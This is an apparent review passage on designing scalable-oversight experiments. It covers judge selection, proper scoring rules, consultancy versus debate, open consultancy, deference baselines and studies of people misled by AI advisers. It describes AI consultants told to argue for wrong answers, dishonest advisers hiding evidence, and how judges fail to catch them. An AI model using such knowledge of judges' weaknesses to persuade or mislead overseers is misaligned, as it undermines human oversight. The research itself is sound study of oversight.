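Experimenters can select careful judges by their scores only if they have an answer key, and developers have none for the questions nobody can check, where they most need human judgment. Khan and colleagues therefore selected judges without one. They recruited 30 people at $35 an hour and gave them a week of practice on easy questions about magazine articles, showing them the correct answers afterwards. The next week, the recruits judged 24 hard questions without learning the answers. Khan and colleagues dropped anyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They looked at accuracy only after making these cuts, and found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

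Selecting judges by their agreement with the majority is riskier when the arguments are more persuasive. If an argument fools most judges, the few who see through it will disagree with the majority and may lose their places. It is safer to choose the judges before the main experiment, using arguments that nobody has optimized.

Michael and colleagues' 19 participants were much less typical of paid raters. Twelve were undergraduates from a university debating team and six belonged to the research team. Participants argued in some sessions and judged in others. They learned the correct answer after every session because the researchers wanted to know how well judges could do after adjusting to the advisers' tactics. Ordinary raters don't get such feedback, but it may not matter much in a short experiment. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the answers, and accuracy with the model's help rose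 by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

An argument about one question can reveal parts of the story that help with another, so Michael, Khan and their colleagues let each judge see only one question per story. This uses up questions quickly, and Khan and colleagues had only 200 left for all their human experiments. To get the most from them, they used a Latin square, an arrangement in which each judge sees each question once but different judges see it under different conditions. One judge might see question 1 with a single adviser and question 2 with a debate, while another sees them the other way round. This spreads hard questions and able judges evenly across the conditions. Michael and colleagues had less control, because they added the single-adviser condition four months after the debates began, when the group of participants had changed.

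### Blinding and verified quotations

Judges should learn which answer is right only from the arguments. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so they withheld both sides' latest speeches from the judge until both were ready. They also hid participants' names until the session ended. Khan and colleagues gave the AI the same instructions whether its answer was right or wrong, since telling only one side to deceive could change its style in ways a judge would notice.

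Random assignment also has to be unpredictable for each judge. If every judge met exactly as many right answers as wrong ones, someone who had just accepted several in a row could guess that the next was wrong. Khan and colleagues therefore drew the single adviser's side at random each time. Some judges then saw more right answers than others, so the researchers calculated accuracy as the average of the true acceptance rate (the share of right answers that judges accept) and the share of wrong answers that judges reject.

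Judges will notice whether they have one adviser or two, but they don't need to know how many drafts the AI wrote or which model wrote them. An experimenter who varies selection pressure can present the levels in random order and describe them all in the same words, unless the experiment studies what judges do when they know the level.

If the story is hidden, an adviser could also invent a different one. Michael and colleagues prevented this by marking genuine quotations in yellow, and allowed each debater 250 characters of quotation per turn. In Khan and colleagues' system, a program compares each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks it as verified or unverified. Of the 16 judges who answered the team's questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. A verified quotation can still mislead if the adviser leaves out the passage that contradicts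 it, which is the kind of selection the experiment is meant to study.

### Paying judges to state their real confidence

To measure calibration, the experimenter needs judges to report how sure they really are. A scoring rule turns a stated probability into a score once the truth is known. The rule is strictly proper if judges get their highest expected score by stating their real belief, and a lower one by stating anything else. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with this rule:

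score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigns to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds of argument the judge requests. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge scores −0.15 for assigning a probability of 90% to the correct answer, −1 for 50%, and −3.32 for 10%.

Suppose a judge believes that answer A is right with probability q but states r. Leaving out the charge for extra rounds, the expected score is q log₂(r) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r). Its slope is proportional to q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = q, so the judge gets the highest expected score by stating their true belief. The charge doesn't depend on r, so it doesn't change this result.

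The table shows the expected score of a judge who is really 70% sure of an answer, under this rule and two others. The quadratic rule, which is also strictly proper, pays 1 − (1 − p)². The last rule pays p, which looks fair but isn't proper.

| Probability the judge states | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule | Payment of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | −0.88 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
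| 95% | −1.35 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 from the judge's score for each extra round, because a long enough debate would reveal the whole story and close the judge's gap in knowledge. They chose 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would benefit from one more round if it raised their confidence to 92%, which increases the expected score by 0.067, from −0.469 to −0.402. But a rational judge at 90% can't expect another round to raise their confidence, because their possible later beliefs must average 90%, as in the example of the prosecutor and the courtroom judge. The judge can still expect to gain from being better informed. If the next round is equally likely to leave the judge at 82% or 98%, the expected gain is 0.058, which is more than the deduction. If it is equally likely to leave the judge at 85% or 95%, the expected gain is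 only 0.021 and the judge should stop. Judges often stopped too early, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round acted as a further penalty.

A badly designed bonus can make a judge look overconfident. Suppose a judge sees 100 answers, half of them right. She is 95% sure about 40 of them and has no idea about the other 60. If she can say "unsure" without penalty, she gives 40 firm verdicts, of which 38 are correct, and accepts one of the 50 wrong answers. Now suppose she earns a dollar for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong verdict or for "unsure". Guessing earns her 50 cents on average, so she never says "unsure". She gives 100 firm verdicts, of which about 68 are correct, and accepts about 16 of the 50 wrong answers. Her false acceptance rate has risen from 2% to 32%, although her knowledge hasn't changed. An experimenter could mistake this effect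 of the bonus for an effect of the AI's arguments.

A proper scoring rule works only if judges understand it. Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score during practice, and many of them concluded that they should always state the highest possible confidence. The researchers then removed the score, asked for honest probabilities and had all the judges play a calibration training game for an hour or two. Their form didn't allow an answer of 50%, so a judge who had no idea which answer was right had to favor one slightly.

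Judges also need a reason to care about their scores. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of score, and ranked them on a leaderboard. A ranking may motivate competitive people, but it rewards finishing first, so a judge who has fallen behind has a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities. Paying judges according to each score avoids this. The quadratic rule suits such payments better than the logarithmic rule because its payments can't fall below zero.

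### Checks before the experiment begins

- Show some judges the question and both answers with no argument. Their accuracy is the level that arguments have to improve on, and it may be above 50%.
- Ask people who have read the source whether the answer key is right. Michael and colleagues estimated from their debaters' ratings that flawed questions limited even a perfect judge to about 92.5%.
- Run all conditions over the same period, and draw answer order and the adviser's side at random.
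- Ask a few trial judges how they would earn the most. If they say "by always being certain", explain the rule better or change it.
- Ask the AI each question directly, giving it exactly the information it will have when it argues.

Experimenters often skip the last check. If an AI hasn't seen the passage that contains the answer, it can't find the best evidence for a right answer, and its wrong answers may come from ignorance rather than pressure to persuade. Critics of Wen and colleagues' study raised this problem because its model received truncated texts. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem with GPQA, where their AI debaters seemed to know too little science to argue persuasively. On the QuALITY stories, by contrast, an AI with the full text answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Experimenters can separately report the questions that the AI gets wrong, so that its ignorance doesn't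 count as the judges' failure.

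## Choosing what the optimized argument is compared with

Judges' accuracy can't be interpreted without a comparison, and researchers disagree about which comparison is fair. Suppose people judge 74% of questions correctly after reading an argument that an AI selected to persuade them. If they would have scored 60% with no argument, the AI helped them on balance. If they would have scored 84% with a second adviser arguing the other side, it would be better to collect their verdicts that way. If the AI's answers were right 90% of the time, the judges would have done better to accept every answer without reading the arguments.

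### The judge alone

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of judges who see the question and both answers but no argument. If judges score lower than this after reading an argument, the argument has made their judgments worse.

A second comparison gives the judge the whole source, such as the story that the other judges can't see. It measures how much worse judges do when the source is hidden. Kenton and colleagues found that all their AI judges, even the weak models, did best when they could read the article rather than rely on advisers' arguments about it.

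This second comparison is possible only when the judge's disadvantage comes from not seeing a text. On a mathematics problem, the judge has already seen everything, so the only comparison left is with no argument, which is a hard baseline to beat. On tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weaker AI judges little or no advantage over answering alone. A judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after a debate than without one. A judge can therefore do better with one kind of argument than with another, even if it would have done just as well with no argument.

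When the text is hidden, however, a judge who reads arguments can too easily beat one who reads none, because an adviser's quotations reveal something about the story even if the adviser is dishonest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls this the weak baseline problem. Experimenters therefore want a comparison in which the judge also gets arguments and quotations, but under different rules.

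### Consultancy, step by step

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy for this purpose. One adviser, the consultant, tries to convince the judge of an answer that chance has assigned.

1. The experimenter picks a question with one right and one wrong answer, and draws at random which of them the consultant will defend.
2. The consultant, who has read the story, writes up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of verified quotation. These limits are twice a debater's, so a round of consultancy can contain as much text as a round of debate.
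3. The judge, who hasn't read the story, replies with questions or demands and states a probability for each answer.
4. They continue until the judge decides to stop, and the judge's last probabilities are the verdict.

The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time so that judges learn nothing from which answer it defends. They can beat 50% accuracy only by weighing what it writes. A judge who ignores the arguments in a debate also scores 50%, since one debater is always right and the other always wrong. The experimenter can therefore compare judges' accuracy in the two formats directly.

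The even split also makes consultancy a direct test of whether verdicts are informative. If judges accept a share *a* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − f) = ½ + (a − f)/2

Accuracy is above 50% exactly when judges accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a person who lacks expertise evaluates a single expert who can't be trusted. In consultancy, the experimenter tells the expert to mislead in half of all cases, whereas any pressure to mislead in ordinary training is a side effect. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real model may be right much more than half the time, which is the main reason other researchers object to consultancy as a baseline.

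### The first human study

In Michael and colleagues' study, 19 participants completed 413 sessions on the QuALITY stories. The judges were always people. The advisers were either people, most of them competitive debaters, or GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023.

| Condition | Sessions | Judges correct | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
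| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference. Human debates were also shorter than human consultancies, and judges needed less of the story to decide them (3.5% of the text on average, against 5.8%).

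The last column uses the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier, under which a judge who states 50% at the outset and stops scores −1. Judges in human consultancy averaged −1.24, so the average judge would have scored better by doing that. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 points of the −1.24. Judges were right three times out of four, but their confident mistakes lost them about as many points as their correct answers gained.

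Judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant defended it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They also accepted the right answer less often with GPT-4, 74% of the time compared with about 88% for human consultants (a figure inferred from judges' overall accuracy of 74% with human consultants). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, which may be a result of its training in honesty, and that catching it in a lie gave the judge a strong clue. When GPT-4 was honest, there was no lie to catch, so judges still had some doubt.

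The more skilful consultants raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by 27. The n-argument model predicts this pattern when selection pressure is high. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, so the human consultants are probably a better guide to current AI than GPT-4 is.

Michael and colleagues also read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 in each format, and labelled each with one or more causes.

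| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest adviser didn't use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest adviser played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |

They argue from this that debate should improve as advisers become more skilful while consultancy gets worse, because a better honest debater will find evidence that a weaker one missed, whereas a better dishonest consultant will hide it more thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but the accuracy figures hardly support it. Accuracy was six points higher with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, and six points lower with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, but neither difference is statistically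 significant. A more skilful dishonest debater may also find tricks that the people in this study didn't.

The late start of the consultancy sessions also meant that judges had less practice at consultancy than at debate. Michael and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for each judge's skill to check whether a change in the mix of judges could explain the result. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained, but it was barely significant (p = 0.049). The model can't correct for practice, however. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were already experienced with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. The feedback sessions produced useful tactics, such as asking for quotations from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. The gap might have been smaller if judges had practiced consultancy as much as debate.

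Later evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate improved people's accuracy but consultancy didn't.

### Should the adviser choose its side?

No company would deploy an AI that defends a random answer. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should let the adviser choose which answer to defend, even if it is secretly working against them. In his scheme, the adviser picks a side and argues for it, the judge estimates the probability that this side is right, and the adviser receives that probability as its reward. After training, the developer takes the adviser's chosen side as the answer, without consulting a judge.

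Suppose the judge accepts the best argument for the right answer 70% of the time, and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, the judge's verdict is correct 55% of the time. In open consultancy, an adviser that wants reward and knows these figures always picks the right answer, whatever its private aims, because the judge accepts it more often. Training has turned a small advantage for the right answer into an adviser that picks it every time. If the two percentages are swapped, the judge's verdict in ordinary consultancy is correct 45% of the time, and the adviser in open consultancy never picks the right answer.

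Roger argues that open consultancy can beat debate when persuasion depends partly on luck. Suppose arguments for the truth are more convincing on average, but only by a fifth of a standard deviation. In a debate, a judge who compares one argument from each side will pick the right one about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an adviser that can't predict the luck does best by defending the truth every time. Roger concedes that this model is unrealistic, partly because it assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge also sees an opposing one.

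Khan, first author on the study of persuasive debaters, disputed that assumption. A judge without expertise might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and also accept one that it is irrational, if the two are presented separately. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. Khan therefore saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing in consultancy. Where it isn't, a hostile adviser that can choose its side will take every opportunity to mislead. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

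Both positions in this dispute depend on how often a falsehood is easier to defend than the truth. A developer can measure this directly through consultancy in which the adviser is assigned a side. The developer can't learn it by letting the adviser choose, because an adviser that avoids hard-to-defend answers never shows how judges would have responded to them.

### A judge who always agrees

One of the researchers who ran the consultancy experiments defended the even split in a reply to Roger's post. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90% without supervising the model at all. The table compares this judge with one who evaluates each answer, accepting 85% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

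| | Consultancy (adviser right 50% of the time) | Open consultancy (adviser right 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who always agrees | 50% | 90% |
| Judge who pays attention | 72.5% | 82.5% |

In consultancy, the attentive judge is 22.5 points more accurate than a judge who reads nothing, but in open consultancy the same judge, though equally discerning, is 7.5 points less accurate. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy in open consultancy would therefore prefer the judge who reads nothing, whose verdicts carry no information.

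The attentive judge's verdicts are still informative in open consultancy. An acceptance raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 95%, and a rejection lowers it to 69%. But a rejected answer is still more likely right than wrong, so a judge who knew these figures and wanted only to be correct would accept every answer. Those verdicts would not help the developer tell right answers from wrong ones.

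Open consultancy also yields few sessions in which the AI argues for a wrong answer, and these matter most. They make up about 10 of every 100 sessions, compared with 50 in consultancy. If judges accept 40% of wrong answers, the standard error of the estimated false acceptance rate is about 15 percentage points with 10 such sessions and 7 with 50.

Kenton and colleagues used AI judges to test consultants that argued for an assigned answer and consultants that argued for an answer they chose, which is called open consultancy. For open consultancy, they used the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model would have given if asked directly. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those involving images. The judges mostly agreed with it, whether or not it was right.

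Kenton and colleagues also created open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and another opposes it. The AI judges caught many more of the model's mistakes than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right answers. On hidden-text questions, their overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy than in open debate, as one would expect when the model's answer is usually right. Kenton and colleagues still consider open debate more promising for training, where it matters most that a weak judge notices when a stronger model is wrong.

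This experiment doesn't test Roger's proposal, because the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway and wasn't trained to choose the side it could defend best. Roger's argument depends on whether such training leads an AI towards the truth or towards convenient falsehoods.

In the experiment, AI judges were worse at spotting wrong answers that the consultant had chosen than wrong answers it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average for everyone. If so, consultancy with assigned sides underestimates how often judges accept the mistakes an AI makes on its own.

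Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, kept open consultancy as their main baseline and changed the measure instead. An AI wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic then agreed or disagreed. The scoring of AI judges gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so judges couldn't score well by accepting everything. Debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairs of models, and in those pairs it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points while hardly changing how often judges rejected right solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. These results suggest that debate can help even when the single adviser is free to be honest.

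### Hearing both sides

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two, and sees each adviser respond to the other. To separate these differences, Arnesen, Rein and Michael added two intermediate conditions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about QuALITY stories before an AI judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo further trained on human verdicts. Without that training, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

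| Condition | What the judge does | Accuracy (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Judges one case, for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Judges a case for each answer separately, and the experimenter averages the results | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Judges both cases together, written by advisers who never see each other's arguments | 75% |
| Debate | Judges both cases together, after each adviser has seen the other's opening | 77% |

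Averaging two separate verdicts gains four points, perhaps partly because a judge who is too trusting overrates both sides and the errors cancel. Reading the two cases together adds three more. Only the last two points could come from refutation, where one adviser exposes the other's errors. Debate's inventors stressed this mechanism.

Even those two points may have another cause. The advisers in double consultancy had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, while the debaters had trained against one. Arnesen and colleagues found that the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before this training. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The AI judge was also just as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither adviser could respond to the other.

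Elasky and colleagues likewise found that the whole benefit of debate came from the critic's first message and that later rebuttals added nothing. But on programming problems, adding a second independent consultant to open consultancy didn't close the gap with debate, because neither consultant's task was to check the other's work.

These results come from AI judges, and people may make more use of rebuttals. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a quarter of wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim. None of these studies ran double consultancy with people, so the ten-point advantage of human debate could come mostly from hearing both sides, which is much easier to arrange than a debate. An experimenter can estimate the first step without running more sessions by using ensembled consultancy, which averages the probabilities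 of two people who heard opposite cases on the same question.

### Scoring the adviser instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to both kinds of consultancy. To show the problem with letting the adviser choose, they describe OpenTrust, a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would beat most forms of supervision on accuracy even though the judge does no supervision. They also argue that when sides are assigned, a win for debate is unsurprising and shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

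They propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the right one, and p₂ the probability when it argues for the wrong one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₂

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability p₁ = 0.8 and a lying one with probability p₂ = 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero, as it should be. In a debate between identical advisers who speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever adviser is being scored, so p₂ = 1 − p₁. A judge who assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 then produces an ASD of 1.39.

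The logarithm's drawback is that it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge who believes the truthful AI with probability 0.08 and the lying one with probability 0.06 also produces 0.29, despite almost never believing either AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a quadratic version in practice, to avoid infinite values. Their formula simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂), which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

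The quadratic version is closely related to the measure it was meant to replace. In consultancy with an even split, judges give the right answer an average probability of ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2. The quadratic ASD is four times the amount by which this average exceeds one half. The same is true for simultaneous debate, so the quadratic ASD and the average probability rank the two formats identically. The proposal gives a good reason to score truthful and lying advisers separately, but it doesn't make consultancy with assigned sides obsolete.

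In their own small experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had an AI judge (GPT-4o mini) consider 100 school mathematics problems. The quadratic ASD was about 1.4 for debate, 1.2 for the judge alone and 1.2 for a single one-sided argument. It was only about 0.3 for consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions. They conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, but differences in the instructions could also explain the result. The AI that wrote the single argument was told to expect an opponent, while the consultant was told that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that its arguments needn't be correct. An experiment to test whether the questions were responsible would have to give both advisers the same instructions.

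### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do judges do better with a possibly dishonest adviser than alone? | Consultancy against no argument |
| How much does hiding the source cost the judge? | Any condition against full access to the source |
| Can judges tell right answers from wrong ones when they hear one side? | Right against wrong assigned answers, within consultancy |
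| How often do judges accept the mistakes an AI really makes? | Open consultancy, counting only its wrong answers |
| Does hearing the other side help? | Double consultancy against single consultancy |
| Does refutation help? | Debate against double consultancy, with identically trained advisers |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of selection. If judges score 74% with one highly persuasive consultant and 84% in a debate, the difference shows the value of an opponent, not how the search for persuasive arguments affected their judgment. To measure that effect, the experimenter needs two groups of judges in consultancy, with the same questions and the same assigned answers. One group reads the AI's first draft, and the other reads the most persuasive of many drafts. A third group that reads no argument shows whether either draft made judges more accurate.

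The AI must be assigned a side in this experiment. If it could choose its answer, a longer search might change which answers it defends as well as how well it defends them, and both would affect the judges' accuracy. Open consultancy, in which the AI does choose, is useful afterwards to check whether judges respond the same way when the AI defends a wrong answer it chose as when it was assigned one. This check needs many more questions, because a good model chooses few wrong answers.

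## Separating persuasion from prior belief and deference

A judge who accepts an answer after reading an argument for it may have believed the answer all along, or may trust the AI enough to accept whatever it recommends. In either case the argument may have contributed nothing. Measuring accuracy only at the end can't distinguish these cases from persuasion. The experimenter also needs to know what judges believed at the start and how accurate they would have been by simply trusting the AI.

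### What trust alone justifies

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI picks the right one 75% of the time. Its choice is then three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong, so by Bayes' rule the choice alone multiplies the odds on that answer by 3. The argument may multiply them again:

odds after = odds before × 3 × likelihood ratio of the argument

Assume that the judge knows the AI is right 75% of the time, and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Before reading the AI's argument, a judge with no opinion should be 75% sure of its answer, and a judge who was 60% sure of the other answer should now be 67% sure of the AI's. Rejecting the AI's answer makes sense only if everything else the judge has learnt favours the other one by more than 3 to 1.

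Deference is accepting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without weighing the argument. A judge who always defers is exactly as accurate as the AI, so the AI's accuracy is the deference baseline. Consultancy assigns the adviser's answer at random, so the baseline is 50% and the 3 in the formula becomes a 1.

An experimenter can separate prior belief, deference and persuasion by asking people for a probability three times: after they read the question, after they see the AI's bare answer, and after they read the argument. The first estimate gives their prior belief, the change after the answer measures deference, and the further change after the argument measures persuasion. Stating a view early may make people cling to it, so it is worth having another group give only a final verdict.

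Comparing separate groups of judges can also isolate the effect of the arguments. Elasky and Nakasako showed some AI judges two proposed solutions to programming problems and showed others the arguments as well. The judges accepted 30% of wrong solutions when they saw no arguments, 39% when two advisers argued separately, and 90% when the advisers debated. An odd debate format may explain the 90%, since *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes dropping debates between two proposers because neither had an incentive to engage with the other. All the benefit these judges got over working alone came from seeing the stronger model's solutions. Without the group that saw only the solutions, the experimenters might have credited that benefit to the arguments.

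### People who did worse than deferring

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against the deference baseline. They recruited 192 people online and told them that a language model was right most of the time. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes), and stated a probability again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

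Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but deferring every time would have produced 75%, and the shortfall is statistically significant (p = 0.007). An experimenter who compared only accuracy before and after would miss this shortfall and call the result a success.

In the published figures, people gave 768 answers, and the model's choice was wrong on 192 of them. People got 72 of those 192 right. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have rejected the model's choice about 100 times when it was right. Their verdicts were informative, because they followed about 82% of the model's right choices and only 62% of its wrong ones. But the choices they rejected were still right nearly 60% of the time, so they lost more right answers than they gained by rejecting them.

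Their stated probabilities show a similar pattern. On average, the odds that people gave to the model's choice rose by a factor of 3.8, not far above the factor of 3 that its record would justify without any conversation. The factor was 4.5 when the model was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of this help was accidental, because in 20 of the 72 rescued answers GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat after picking the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that catching contradictions would work against a more consistent or competently deceptive model.

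Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation. This made them more cautious, and the odds they gave the model's choice rose by a factor of 2.9 instead of 5.0. Their overall accuracy didn't detectably improve, but they were more accurate than the other half on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss on the questions it got right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. However, Kenton and colleagues also saw AI judges catch more of a model's mistakes in open debate.

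The people who read both arguments had a worse Brier score than the other group, 0.376 against 0.329. A Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The other group scored better because they deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a judge is evaluating the arguments.

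### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

A person can also beat the deference baseline without judging carefully. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her 55% on her own. A model answers 70% correctly and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she gets 82%, which is higher than either score, without evaluating anything in the model's output.

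Now suppose the model also scores 70%, but by correctly answering every question she knows and half of the rest. The same strategy then gives her 70%, so she adds nothing to the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy contributed to the gain in Bowman and colleagues' early experiment, where people did better on exam questions with a model's help. Bowman and colleagues had thought that cross-examining the model helped, but when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, people were significantly less likely to be right after more than one turn of conversation. The same pattern appeared in a replication. This evidence is only suggestive, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues also concede that the strategy doesn't explain the gains on the QuALITY stories. Still, the possibility that it contributed elsewhere is a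 good reason to report accuracy separately for questions that judges could have answered alone.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Seven minutes with a chatbot gave people little time to check anything, so Recchia and colleagues allowed more in a second study. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave one probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, another after reading them, and a final one after searching the web for about twenty minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

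People were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. After about 1,700 hours of searching, neither group was more accurate than if it had always believed GPT-4.

The probabilities they gave along the way could have hidden this. Among those without the list, the odds on the right answer rose by a factor of 3.2 between the first and last reports, and by 2.2 during the web search alone. This rise doesn't show that the search helped people find the truth, because they also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers during it. If an AI is right three times in four, any general drift towards its answers will raise the average odds on the right one. The experimenter has to look at the AI's wrong answers separately to see whether the drift depends on the answer being right.

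Recchia and colleagues attribute such drift to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Their design can't rule out the alternative that the web itself misled people on the questions that had misled GPT-4. Testing this would take a large group that searched without seeing the AI's answer, and their group had ten people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, that their null results apply to these simple forms of help and are little evidence about better ones.

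### Persuasion without information

In consultancy, deferring to the adviser doesn't improve judges' accuracy, so changes in accuracy are easier to interpret, but they can still hide a lot of persuasion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the advisers, with scientific sources to cite, and judges could question it over three rounds. The study ran 448 sessions each of consultancy and debate.

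Rahman and colleagues reported consultancy results by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed with it beforehand. Acceptance rates calculated from those results give a very different picture of the consultant's effect from overall accuracy, which fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%.

| Judges | Consultant's answer | Accepted before the session | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
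| All | Right | 62% | 84% |
| All | Wrong | 39% | 63% |
| Mainstream | Right | 63% | 86% |
| Mainstream | Wrong | 36% | 71% |
| Sceptical | Right | 61% | 82% |
| Sceptical | Wrong | 42% | 53% |

The consultant raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when it was right and by 24 when it was wrong, so it persuaded the judges without making them better informed. Before it wrote anything, they already accepted right answers 23 points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards the gap was 21 points. An experimenter who measured only the final verdicts might have credited the arguments for that gap.

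Judges who already agreed with the consultant provided little check on it, accepting 90% of its right answers and 81% of its wrong ones. Judges who initially disagreed accepted 75% and 51%. The judges who disagreed may have read more critically, or those who rightly disagreed may have had better reasons for their initial verdict. Recording confidence along with the initial verdict would help separate these explanations. Nobody searched for GPT-4o's most persuasive drafts, so these rates are a baseline before any selection pressure is applied.

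On COVID-19 claims, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. It finished ten points ahead of consultancy, but it had started about two points ahead. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges of climate claims and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. Since the COVID-19 lead was 10, the climate lead was presumably about 4.

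Rahman and colleagues stress that debate helped mainstream judges most. On COVID-19, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and by 4.7 among sceptics (p = 0.2). But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ. The researchers tested directly whether debate's advantage depends on the judge's outlook, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so it is plausible but still unproved that mainstream judges benefit more.

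### Testing the difference directly

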